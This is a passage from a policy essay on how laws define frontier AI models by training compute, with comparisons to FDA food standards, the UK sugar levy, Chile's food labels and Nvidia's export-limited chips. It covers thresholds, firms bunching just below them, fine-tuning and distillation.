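Improvements in algorithmic efficiency keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate that efficiency improves two- to sixfold each year. At those rates, an ability that takes 10^26 operations now would take between 2.8 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25 operations two years from now. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute a major developer needed to reach a modest score on their test fell about 50-fold during the period they studied.

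Such gains may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of better algorithms might have improved efficiency only 20-fold for models trained with 10^16 operations, but thousands of times for much larger ones. A drafter should therefore not apply one yearly rate to models of every size. The estimate is broadly consistent with the 50-fold fall, since even the smallest model in that comparison used more than 10^21 operations.

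Reinforcement learning after the first stage of training also makes it harder to infer a model's abilities from its total training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that instruction fine-tuning took only about 1 percent as much compute as the first stage for Meta's Llama 3 405B. About 20 percent of the training budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, reportedly went to training after that stage, and the model's reasoning improved disproportionately. The EU and state laws both count this later training toward the total, but two models with the same total could still have quite different abilities, depending on how their developers divided the compute between stages.

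The compute used to train a base model still seems to limit what later training can achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated how well models near the top of the range perform for a given amount of that compute. Among models with later training, this upper limit rose consistently with compute. A regulator can therefore treat compute as better evidence of how good a model could become than of how good it already is.

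**Compute spent while answering** is not counted in the training total. A reasoning model works through many intermediate steps before it answers, and a user can run any model several times and keep the best result. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that the EU Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's emerging code for frontier AI all set thresholds without addressing this compute. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in one that uses more compute while answering.

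Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which leading developers have since widely adopted, so their results for the frontier are somewhat dated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) includes reasoning models and combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 on that scale, while o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, scored 2.16 at its high setting. A single scale hides specialisation, such as the better-than-predicted coding results of some Claude models, but the ranking is a problem for anyone who relies on training compute alone.

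*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes adding the two kinds of compute together:

capability ≈ *a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(compute spent while answering)

The weights *a* and *b* determine how much compute per answer can substitute for training compute. If the weights were equal, a developer could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute by using ten times as much compute on each answer. The formula is sensible as a forecast but awkward as a class definition, because compute per answer depends on how someone uses the model. The same model could be in the class when a customer asked it to think for an hour and outside it for the next question.

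Erben and colleagues conclude that training compute remains the best measure available before release, although its link with capability has weakened. They recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability. In a 2024 critique, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that small models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that the EU can designate small but capable models by another route. California, New York and Illinois have no such route, so this defence does not apply to their thresholds.

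### Regulating the developer

A legislature could avoid many of these problems by placing duties on developers regardless of the properties of their individual models. The law would cover developers based on their revenue or research spending, and the duties would apply to everything they built.

Defining the class by a property of the company, such as its revenue, has practical advantages. A company knows its revenue before it trains a model. A regulator would not have to decide when a model that changes every few weeks has become a new one, a distinction that Erben and colleagues expect to become harder to draw. The 41-fold spread within companies also suggests that the compute used for one model is a noisy sign of what its developer can achieve. Some safeguards, such as good security and protection for whistleblowers, apply to the whole organisation, and a company needs them whether its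 latest model used 9 × 10^25 operations or 2 × 10^26.

One objection is that a company's size is an even weaker sign of danger than compute. A supermarket chain with billions in revenue might train a small model to forecast demand for lettuce, and a law based on revenue alone would treat it as a major AI developer. Counting only spending on AI would help, but accountants would have to decide which salaries and failed experiments to include. Erben and colleagues raise the same problem with thresholds based on training cost.

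The more serious objection to covering only big companies is that abilities spread to smaller ones. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, the least compute that had achieved their modest score fell by a factor of almost 8,000 when small developers were included, and by a factor of 50 among major developers alone. That score is far below what a frontier law is meant to cover, but if more dangerous abilities follow the same path, a law limited to big companies will miss them. Such a law will also no longer reach a model once its developer publishes the parameters and someone else modifies it.

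The state laws already combine the two approaches, but it would be better to choose between them for each duty. Rules on security, internal use and whistleblowers could depend on the developer, with some test to exclude the supermarket, while rules on testing and reporting a particular model could depend on that model.

### Fruit, softness and compute

The comparison with food is weakest here. Fruit is part of jam, so an inspector who measures it is measuring what the buyer paid for, and no improvement in technique will turn 25 parts of fruit into 45. Training compute, by contrast, is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. A regulator could therefore count every operation correctly and still put a dangerous model outside the class.

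White bread offers a closer parallel than jam. At hearings on the bread standard, the FDA opposed a new family of emulsifiers that kept loaves soft, arguing that they would deceive shoppers, who squeezed bread to judge its freshness. In a taste test, four out of five women picked the softened bread as fresher. A statistician for the other side replied that the women simply liked soft bread. The FDA eventually kept the emulsifiers out of the standard.

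The softener made a loaf seem fresher than it was, whereas efficient training makes a model seem less capable than it is when capability is judged by training compute. The FDA could protect the squeeze test by excluding an ingredient, but a legislature can hardly forbid developers to train efficiently. If the legislature defines the class by training compute, it also needs a way to include a capable model that falls below the threshold.

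## Setting the number and predicting how firms respond

After choosing a property, a drafter has to set a number for it, and firms will then adjust to that number. The FDA's best-known fight over a number, which concerned peanut butter, lasted eleven years, and by the end the two sides were three percentage points apart.

### Ninety percent peanuts

Peanut butter was originally ground peanuts with salt and sometimes sugar. The oil separated and the product spoiled quickly, so manufacturers began adding hydrogenated vegetable oil, whose higher melting point keeps the mixture stable. The added oils and sweeteners also cost less than peanuts. In 1958 Procter & Gamble launched Jif, which was only 75 percent peanuts. Boyce (2016), in *When does it stop being peanut butter?*, reports that the FDA decided Jif could not be called peanut butter.

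In July 1959 the FDA announced that a survey had found products labelled "peanut butter" in which cheaper oils had cut the peanut content by as much as 20 percent. It proposed a minimum of 95 percent peanuts. Many shoppers evidently liked a sweeter product that spread easily, and in 1961 the FDA lowered the proposed minimum to 90 percent and allowed more sweeteners, while the manufacturers' association wanted 87 percent.

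Agency staff noticed that the strongest support for 87 percent came from the two largest producers, Corn Products, which made Skippy, and Derby Foods, which made Peter Pan. Together they had 36 percent of the market. Ruth Desmond, co-founder of the Federation of Homemakers, demanded 95 percent and told reporters that she was holding out for 95 to get 90. Her group later sued over the word "imitation".

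The hearings took twenty weeks between late 1965 and early 1966 and produced a transcript of nearly 8,000 pages. Chemists testified about hydrogenation, and a Harvard nutritionist testified that it made no nutritional difference whether peanut butter contained 75 or 97 percent peanuts. The FDA issued its final order in July 1968, setting the minimum at 90 percent. The two companies appealed to the Third Circuit and lost in *Corn Products Company v. Department of Health Education and Welfare* (1970).

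The court's opinion gives enough of the recipes to show what the last three points were worth. Peter Pan contained 9.6 percent dextrose, 1.7 percent stabiliser and 1.7 percent seasoning, which makes 13 percent. To reach 10 without touching the other two, Derby had to cut the dextrose to 6.6 percent, and it could restore the sweetness with a small amount of something stronger. The saving at stake was

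saving per pound of peanut butter = 0.03 × (price of peanuts − price of the replacement)

If peanuts cost 20 cents a pound more than the replacement, an illustrative figure, the saving is 0.6 cents per pound. That is trivial to a shopper, but a company selling 100 million pounds a year would save $600,000.

Corn Products had more to lose from how the FDA counted ingredients than from the required percentage of peanuts. Skippy contained 8.5 percent partially hydrogenated peanut oil, which the standard treated as an added ingredient, leaving only 1.5 percent for sugar and salt. The company argued that the oil should count as peanut. If the FDA had agreed, Skippy would have been about 95.5 percent peanuts and would have passed even the 1959 proposal. Procter & Gamble had already argued the opposite for Jif. According to OU Kosher's *Peanut Butter II*, an article from a kosher certification agency,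 the 1961 draft allowed hydrogenated peanut oil but no other hydrogenated oil. Procter & Gamble's lawyers replied that hydrogenation makes vegetable oils practically alike. The FDA accepted this argument, so Jif kept its stabiliser and Skippy lost its claim to be a purer product.

The FDA wanted 90 percent peanuts rather than 87 mainly to stop the peanut content from declining. Its surveys in 1963 and 1965 found that most manufacturers already used 90 percent and that some of the others once had. Peanuts were the most expensive ingredient, so a producer that stayed at 90 percent had higher costs than competitors that used less. The Third Circuit accepted that 87 percent might have been just as reasonable, but the choice between reasonable numbers belonged to the agency, and the companies had to change only their formulas, not their equipment.

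The companies also found a loophole in the standard. Because the oil content of peanuts varies from crop to crop, the FDA let manufacturers add or remove peanut oil, as long as the finished product was no more than 55 percent fat. Corn Products showed that this permitted a peanut butter with only 68 percent peanuts. One such recipe is 68 parts peanuts (containing about 33 parts oil), 22 parts added peanut oil, and 10 parts sugar and salt. A government witness called the possibility more hypothetical than real. The judges said the FDA could amend the standard if anyone tried it, since wording that limits conduct "is no match for human ingenuity".

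During the hearings Desmond suggested the name "peanut spread" for products below the minimum peanut content, and a similar name was eventually used. When Skippy, Jif and Peter Pan developed lower-fat versions in 1994, the FDA told the makers to call them spreads or petition for a new standard. The FDA allowed one such product, with about 40 percent other ingredients, to be called "reduced fat peanut butter spread", which still contains the protected words "peanut butter".

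### A sugar levy and a warning label

The peanut butter record mostly covers what companies said they would have to do. We have measurements of what companies actually did under two more recent food rules. The UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy taxes manufacturers and importers, and Chile's food law makes manufacturers print warnings. Neither is a standard of identity, but under both a producer gains by staying out of the regulated class, as a developer usually does under a frontier-model law. They are therefore a better guide to how developers will behave than the jam or peanut butter standards.

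The British government announced its levy on sugary drinks in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018. The levy was 18 pence a litre on drinks with 5 to 8 grams of sugar per 100 ml, 24 pence on drinks with more, and nothing on drinks with less. Milk-based drinks, pure fruit juice and small producers were exempt.

Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, analysed 209,637 observations of drinks on supermarket websites, collected on 85 dates between September 2015 and February 2019. They compared what happened with a projection of the trend before the announcement, and did the same for exempt drinks as a check. The share of potentially taxable drinks above 5 grams fell from 51.7 percent to 15.4 percent, 33.8 percentage points below the projection. The share of exempt drinks above 5 grams ended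 7.9 points below its projection, so a small part of the change may have had other causes.

Most companies waited to respond. Scarborough and colleagues found no measurable effect fifty days after the announcement. The share was 19.5 points below trend fifty days before the levy began, and 30.7 points below fifty days after. A lawmaker who looked at the products on sale in May 2016 would have wrongly concluded that companies were not going to respond.

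The researchers also found bunching, a cluster of products just on the favourable side of a numerical line, in this case between 4.5 and 5 grams. They counted products rather than sales. *Soft Drinks Bottling Line* (2026), from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), uses household purchase records and finds that drinks in that band rose from 2 percent of litres sold before the levy to 10 percent afterwards. For example, the two-litre bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, went from 10.3 grams to 4.7.

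Relatively few companies stopped at the middle tier. Luick, Bandy and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy on the soft drink marketplace*, tracked soft drinks sold at Tesco until March 2020. Of 87 drinks that started in the top tier, 39 ended in the bottom tier, below 5 grams, and only 13 in the middle. The rates probably explain this, since moving from the top tier to the middle saved 6 pence a litre and moving from the middle to the bottom saved another 18. A year after the levy began, purchases of middle-tier drinks were 85.8 percent lower than expected, compared with 37.8 percent for the top tier, according to *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households associated with the UK soft drinks industry levy*. A drafter who sets two lines should expect products to gather under the one where the burden increases most. Under the EU AI Act, that line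 is probably 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^23.

Officials badly underestimated how much firms would respond to the levy. The UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025) acknowledges that they forecast £520 million in revenue for the first year and collected £240 million. The document also slightly understates the response. It subtracts 33.8 points from 51.7 and reports that 17.9 percent of drinks remained above the levy's sugar threshold, but the 33.8 points are the gap between the observed share and the projected trend. It then derives a reformulation rate of 65 percent and uses that as its central assumption for the next change to the levy. The observed share fell from 51.7 to 15.4 percent, a drop of about 70 percent.

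The lost revenue was good news for a government that wanted less sugar in drinks. The IFS cites an estimate that the levy cut purchases by about 18 calories per person per day, with nearly 80 percent of the reduction coming from reformulation. But the ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, points out in its submission *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025) that the levy gives a manufacturer just below the threshold no further reason to remove sugar.

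The government proposed lowering the threshold to 4 grams of sugar per 100 ml but settled on 4.5 after producers objected. The new threshold will apply from January 2028, when the levy will also start to cover milk-based drinks with added sugar. The IFS expects the two changes together to save only 0.3 calories per person per day. It also finds that reformulating drinks might now reduce sugar consumption by less than leaving them unchanged and taxing them. If a company cuts a drink's sugar from 4.9 grams to 4.4, each buyer consumes half a gram less per 100 ml. If the company instead pays the tax and raises its price, each buyer who switches to a sugar-free drink consumes 4.9 grams less, so sugar consumption falls by about the same amount if one buyer in ten switches.

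Chile's food labels show a similar pattern, with a black warning as the penalty. From June 2016, a packaged food with added sugar, salt or fat had to carry the warning if it exceeded any of several limits, including 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) studied breakfast cereal by combining the purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers with the nutrition tables of 94 cereals from before and after the rule.

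Sales of labelled cereals fell by an average of 26 percent relative to unlabelled ones. Sales of cereals that shoppers had believed were low in calories fell by about 40 percent and stayed down, while sales of those already known to be unhealthy recovered within months.

Manufacturers therefore had a strong reason to avoid a label, though most didn't manage it. Of 55 cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 were below it two years later, eight of them right at the line. Of 27 above the sugar limit, nine got below it, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams. Weighted by sales before the rule, average sugar content fell by 11.5 percent and calories by 2.8 percent. Bunching varied widely in other foods too. *Food Labeling Policies* describes this variation as consistent with differences in the cost of changing the recipe.

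Barahona and colleagues also modelled where to set the threshold. If recipes never changed, the best threshold would be the one that told shoppers most about which cereals were unhealthy. When manufacturers can change their recipes, the best threshold is lower, because a lower one gives them a reason to improve more. In the model, the lower threshold cut sugar intake by an additional 38 percent and increased the gain to consumers by 20 percent. The model optimistically assumes that companies can remove sugar without changing the taste.

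Lower limits on sugar and calories help in Chile because sugar and calories are themselves the hazard. Lowering a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would cover more models but would not give anyone a reason to make them less dangerous.

### The compute figures and the models above them

Policymakers chose the AI figures much more roughly than the FDA chose 90 percent. In its commentary *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, sees no strong technical basis for the 2023 executive order's figure of 10^26 or for the EU's.

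EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 in December 2023. The Commission said then that this covered the most advanced models available, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. For the broader class of general-purpose models, the Commission first suggested 10^22 in a consultation in April 2025, then raised it to 10^23 three months later. The FDA spent longer than those three months hearing witnesses about a difference of three percentage points.

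The FDA based its 90 percent peanut requirement for peanut butter on what most manufacturers already did. The EU set its 10^25 threshold just below the best models of the day, and the executive order set its threshold above every existing model. Neither AI threshold could keep its position relative to the best models for long, because developers keep using more compute, whereas the peanut content of peanut butter cannot exceed 100 percent.

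Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, had confirmed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP by April 2024 and listed another 86 that might have passed it. The number must now be much higher. By June 2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models from 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP, already more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues wanted the threshold to pick out. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

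The first model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The projection of about 30 such models by 2027, which the Center for Data Innovation attributes to Epoch, is hard to reconcile with the handful that Crowell & Moring counted in 2026. Either the projection was too high or many models have passed the threshold without outsiders noticing. The second is quite possible, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. Erben and colleagues found that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only maker of recent reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

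A count of models also overstates how many companies a law will burden. The 30 models above 10^25 came from 12 developers, and a developer with four frontier models needs only one safety framework. Drafters checking whether a threshold covers too much should count developers as well as models.

### Would developers stop just short?

A developer could get under a compute threshold with little loss in performance. If it planned a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations but trained the same model on 10 percent fewer tokens, the run would use 9.9 × 10^25 operations and the model would not be a frontier model under state law. The estimates from Mertens and colleagues in the previous section imply that a model scoring 50 percent on their test would lose between half a percentage point and one point, which users might not notice.

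The benefit of staying below the line depends on the developer. A large company that already has a frontier model needs a safety framework anyway, so keeping one more model below the line avoids little more than a transparency report. A company about to cross for the first time would avoid every duty in the statute. If bunching appears, it will probably be among those newcomers. The incentive is weaker in the EU, where the Commission can still classify a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk.

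Clustering just under a compute threshold would also be very hard to see from outside. Dozens of models could sit there without producing a visible peak in public data. British researchers could find the pile-up at 4.5 to 5 grams because every bottle states its sugar content, but outside estimates of training compute are much cruder. Because the multiplier in the usual formula can range from 5 to 8, a model with an estimated 9 × 10^25 operations could have used anything from 7.5 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26.

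The state laws make this worse because a developer that never crosses 10^26 operations does not have to report its training compute. A drafter could require a short confidential notice of training compute from, say, 3 × 10^25 operations, and keep the heavier duties at 10^26. The regulator could then see whether models were clustering just below 10^26. Some developers might stay just under the lower threshold instead, but they would give up a lot of compute to avoid a short notice.

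### Chips built to the limit

The AI industry has already designed hardware to fit numerical legal limits. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI models, has repeatedly made versions of its chips for China that stay just inside US export limits.

In October 2022 the US government began requiring a licence to export a chip to China if the chip had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could transfer data to other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it transfers data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

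The rule covered only chips that met all of its conditions, so a chip had to miss only one to fall outside it. Nvidia slowed the link between chips and left the main processing speed alone. This produced the A800, followed by the H800, a similarly modified version of the newer H100.

| Chip | Processing score | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence required from October 2022 |
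| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Below the 2022 link limit |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence required from October 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Below the 2022 link limit |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Below the 2,400 line added in October 2023 |

A year later the government dropped the condition on links, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself for a chip to be controlled, and a lower tier began at 2,400 for chips above a certain performance per square millimetre. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368, 1.3 percent below the lower threshold. Nvidia restored the link to full speed, since link speed no longer counted, and gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. Memory speed was not covered by the rule either, though it matters a great deal for running a finished model. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then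 agreed that summer to let sales resume.

The two generations of chips complied in very different ways. The H20's processing score was about 85 percent lower than the H100's, so it was much worse for training large models. The H800 lost much less of the performance that matters for training. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, a model released in December 2024 that was competitive with leading American models.

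### Removing the hazard or only the duty

A manufacturer that cuts a drink's sugar from 10.3 grams to 4.7 escapes the levy, but it also removes more than half of the sugar the levy was meant to reduce. The H800 escaped the export rule but kept most of the ability the rule was meant to withhold. Bunching below the threshold looks the same in both cases, so bunching alone does not show that a threshold has failed. The drafter also has to check what firms gave up to get below it.

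Even the sugar case has a complication. Luick and colleagues found that the typical share of taxable drinks containing sweeteners rose from 73 to 80 percent after the levy began, and some members of the public told the UK government they worried about the sweeteners' health effects. Firms that remove one hazard may add something else people dislike, though the objection to the substitute is weaker than the objection to leaving the sugar in.

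For AI models, cutting a training run by 10 percent removes the duty but barely reduces the hazard. A developer may also escape the duty by training more efficiently, with no loss of capability. Efficient training is good engineering anyway, so a regulator could rarely show that a developer had adopted it to avoid the law.

A developer could also change a model in a way that does reduce a hazard. Suppose it removes material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model then scores 80 percent on a hacking test instead of 90. If the developer's previous model scored 30 percent, the new one is still far better at hacking.

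A developer gets no credit for that filtering under a compute threshold. Removing a small part of the training data barely changes the number of operations, and replacing it with other text doesn't change it at all. Under a capability threshold, the developer would benefit from filtering only if the threshold fell between the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models. If it were set at 85 percent on the same test, the unfiltered model would be in the regulated class and the filtered one would be outside it. At 50 percent, both would be inside, and the developer would have no legal reason to filter.

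Developers would benefit from a real reduction under the 85 percent line, but the line would also exempt a model with more than twice its predecessor's score. Developers might also train against the test to lower the score without reducing the ability. A drafter who uses a capability threshold should therefore keep some of the test questions secret and change them regularly. It would also help to keep a filtered model in the class and relax only the duties that concern the hazard its developer has reduced. The developer in this example might then have fewer cybersecurity tests to run but would still have to report on biological weapons.

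## Covering modified, blended and derived products

Many products are made by changing something a definition already covers. For example, a dairy removes half the fat from sour cream, or a software company downloads a model and trains it further on legal documents. A class definition has to specify whether the changed product keeps the original's name or duties, and whether the firm that changed it takes on duties of its own.

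### Compound jam

In 1924, officials offered jam makers a "compound" label for products in which fruit made up about 31 to 45 percent of the combined fruit and sugar. This was an early attempt to define a diluted version of a food. The Supreme Court had just condemned a deceptive label for apple cider vinegar, and according to the FDA, the ruling made officials optimistic about stopping misleading labels.

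The makers had little reason to accept, since the label was voluntary and shoppers would have read it as a sign that the jar held something worse than jam. Refusing also carried little risk, because the government had lost most of its prosecutions of accurately labelled alternatives, such as "Fruits in Sugar – Strawberry. Not a Preserve". Strawberry Bred-Spred had too little fruit to qualify even as a compound.

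### Reduced-fat foods and the vitamin problem

Almost seventy years later, the FDA gave modified foods a label that companies wanted to use. Under a general rule from 1993, 21 CFR 130.10, a company may combine a protected name with a nutrition claim that the FDA has defined, such as "reduced fat" or "light", even though the food no longer meets the standard for that name. Sour cream, for example, must normally contain at least 18 percent milkfat, but a dairy that halves the fat to 9 percent can still sell it as light sour cream.

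The recipe may depart from the standard only as far as necessary to support the claim and keep the food working like the original. The dairy can add water, thickeners and other safe ingredients to restore the texture, but it can't replace the milkfat with vegetable oil, because the rule forbids swapping a required ingredient for a similar one from another source. It also can't add anything the standard expressly prohibits, and it must keep a significant amount of every required ingredient.

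The food also must not be nutritionally inferior, as defined in the 1973 rule on imitations, so the company must replace nutrients it removed along with the fat. The food must perform at least one of the original's main functions about as well. If it is much worse at another, such as cooking, the label must warn the buyer.

The product's name includes both the regular food and the change made to it. In the ingredients list, the company puts an asterisk next to any ingredient that the regular food could not contain, or could not contain in that amount.

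This rule conflicted with the peanut butter standard. "Reduced fat" means at least 25 percent less fat, so a serving that normally has 16 grams can have at most 12. The obvious method is to use fewer peanuts, but that also removes niacin and other nutrients, which the general rule required makers to restore. The peanut butter standard prohibited added vitamins, and the general rule did not override such prohibitions, so a company that needed to add vitamins could not comply with both.

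That was the position in 1994, when the FDA told makers of lower-fat peanut butters to call them spreads. The FDA's *Peanut Butter; Amendment of Standard of Identity* (1996) removed the reference to vitamins so that companies could make modified peanut butters under the general rule, but kept the 90 percent minimum for ordinary peanut butter. In principle, a maker could now sell "reduced fat peanut butter" without the word "spread". Jif and Skippy kept the word, perhaps because a recipe with 40 percent other ingredients departs from the standard more than reducing the fat requires.

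A drafter who writes one general rule for modified products should therefore check it against every definition it relies on.

### The one-third rule

The EU AI Act does not specify when a modified model becomes a new one, which, as Sun and colleagues point out, makes it unclear who its provider is. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

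The 70-billion-parameter model from earlier sections took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. A company that fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of legal documents uses 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the limit, and does not become a provider. If the company instead trains the model on another 10 trillion tokens, it uses

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP

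and does become one. The model's total is then 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption of systemic risk applies too.

The new provider of a modified model without systemic risk has to document only the changes it made and the data it added, much as the asterisk on a reduced-fat food's label marks only the ingredients that differ from the standard. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is presumed to be in it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and assess the risks itself.

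The limit is relative because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. With a fixed limit, a firm could become a provider by making a minor change to a very large model.

A downstream firm that doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took uses a limit of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this substitute is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/63 of the real limit. If the original developer keeps its compute secret and the firm can't estimate it, the firm could therefore take on additional duties after training on about 80 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion.

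Ordinary fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so very few firms will reach either limit that way. The Commission accepts this and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* argued that businesses making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". There are also too many modified models to supervise individually. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama on one public website.

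Pistillo and Villalobos suggested a lower line, 15 percent, for deciding when fine-tuning should count towards the threshold in Executive Order 14110. They looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model. By their estimate, a model's prediction error has to fall by 2 percent to stand out from random variation. Under a published scaling law, that requires multiplying the compute by

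0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or adding 14.4 percent, which they rounded up.

The choice between 15 percent and a third matters for reasoning models. DeepSeek reportedly spent about 20 percent of R1's training budget after the first stage, which is a quarter of what it spent on the first stage. A downstream firm that did the same to another company's model would exceed the 15 percent threshold but not the Commission's threshold of a third. Even 15 percent is too high to capture some methods. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

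The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer's own later training, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The rule determines whether an outsider takes on a provider's duties, which the original developer already has. The developer must keep its documentation current and, for a systemic-risk model, keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use. If the rule did apply, a developer could argue that any update below a third was too small to need attention, and that any larger one had produced a new model with a new count.

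The Commission treats training that a contractor does on the developer's behalf as the developer's own. The question is harder when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and who controls the parameters may be an important factor.

Several firms modifying a model in turn can still each stay below the one-third threshold. Suppose one firm adds 30 percent to the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model, and another adds 30 percent to the result. The total reaches about 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the presumption of systemic risk, although neither firm added more than a third. Merging models raises a similar problem, because averaging the parameters of two models takes almost no computation, but the Commission counts the compute used to train both. Merging two models of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP each would produce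 one of 1.26 × 10^25, and it is unclear whether the firm that merged them would be its provider. The Commission could still rely on the underlying test of significant change, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

The state laws have no separate rule for downstream firms. They count computing power from both the original run and later training, so a lightly fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is presumably still a frontier model. But in California and New York, a firm is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 threshold. A small firm would argue that it used only a small fraction of that, and a regulator could reply that the original run counts too. The firm has the better argument, since otherwise a hobbyist with one rented chip could become a frontier developer. Still, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California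 Makeover* (2026), another law firm's alert, advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether they are covered.

### Distillation and New York's deleted clause

Distillation is harder to cover because the new model (the student) can have entirely new parameters and takes only outputs from the old one (the teacher). Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses its answers to train a student with 8 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about one eight-hundredth of the teacher's total. The European Commission tells providers that they need not count the teacher's training compute, but must count the compute used to generate training data that isn't public.

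Pistillo and Villalobos recommend multiplying a student's total by up to about ten to account for the compute that distillation saved. That would raise this student's figure to 2.4 × 10^24, still below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and far below the states' threshold of 10^26. The factor is also rough. In one comparison they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 2.5 times less compute, while developers made another student with 50 times less.

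The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from one of those at a compute cost above $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as any "supervised learning technique" that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

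The clause covered less than it seemed to. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, the price used in an earlier example, the student above would cost about $240,000 to train, so it would not be covered. A student of a student would not be covered whatever its training cost, because the clause required the teacher itself to meet the 10^26 test. A developer could also argue that reinforcement learning guided by a teacher's answers was not supervised learning.

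The biggest limit was that the duties applied only to developers that met the act's $100 million spending test. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a rival's best model would have had a frontier model but no duties. The clause would mainly have reached large laboratories' smaller versions of their own models. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, reports that laboratories routinely make these versions for customers.

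New York's March 2026 amendment deleted the distillation clause along with the rest of the old definition. The replacement follows California's definition, so the legislature may have dropped the clause more for consistency than because it doubted the risks of distillation. A distilled model is now a frontier model in New York only if it meets the same 10^26 test as other models.

### How much ability a student keeps

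Recent experiments suggest that the loophole is large for some abilities and small for others. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions from three commercial models. Its score on school-level maths problems rose from 0.76 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. On a harder maths test, its score rose from 1 percent to only 12 to 16 percent, and training on questions and answers without the worked solutions raised it to 11 percent.

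*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter student model on the text of GPT-5.2's answers. With the best method, the student gained 21 to 41 points on four tests but less than 2 on three others. Interconnects similarly calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged".

Comparing a student's score with its teacher's can also mislead. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes students with 0.6 billion parameters that learned a narrow summarising task from teachers with 8 billion. One student scored 75.1 against its teacher's 88.6, and another scored 56.9 against 68.8. Both scored more than four-fifths as high as their teachers, but the second did no better than the same small model without distillation.

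A student model may also match its teacher's test score while losing other qualities. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) lists calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), resistance to attack, and the boundary between requests the model should answer and those it should refuse. The worst case for a safety law would be a student that kept a dangerous skill but lost the refusals.

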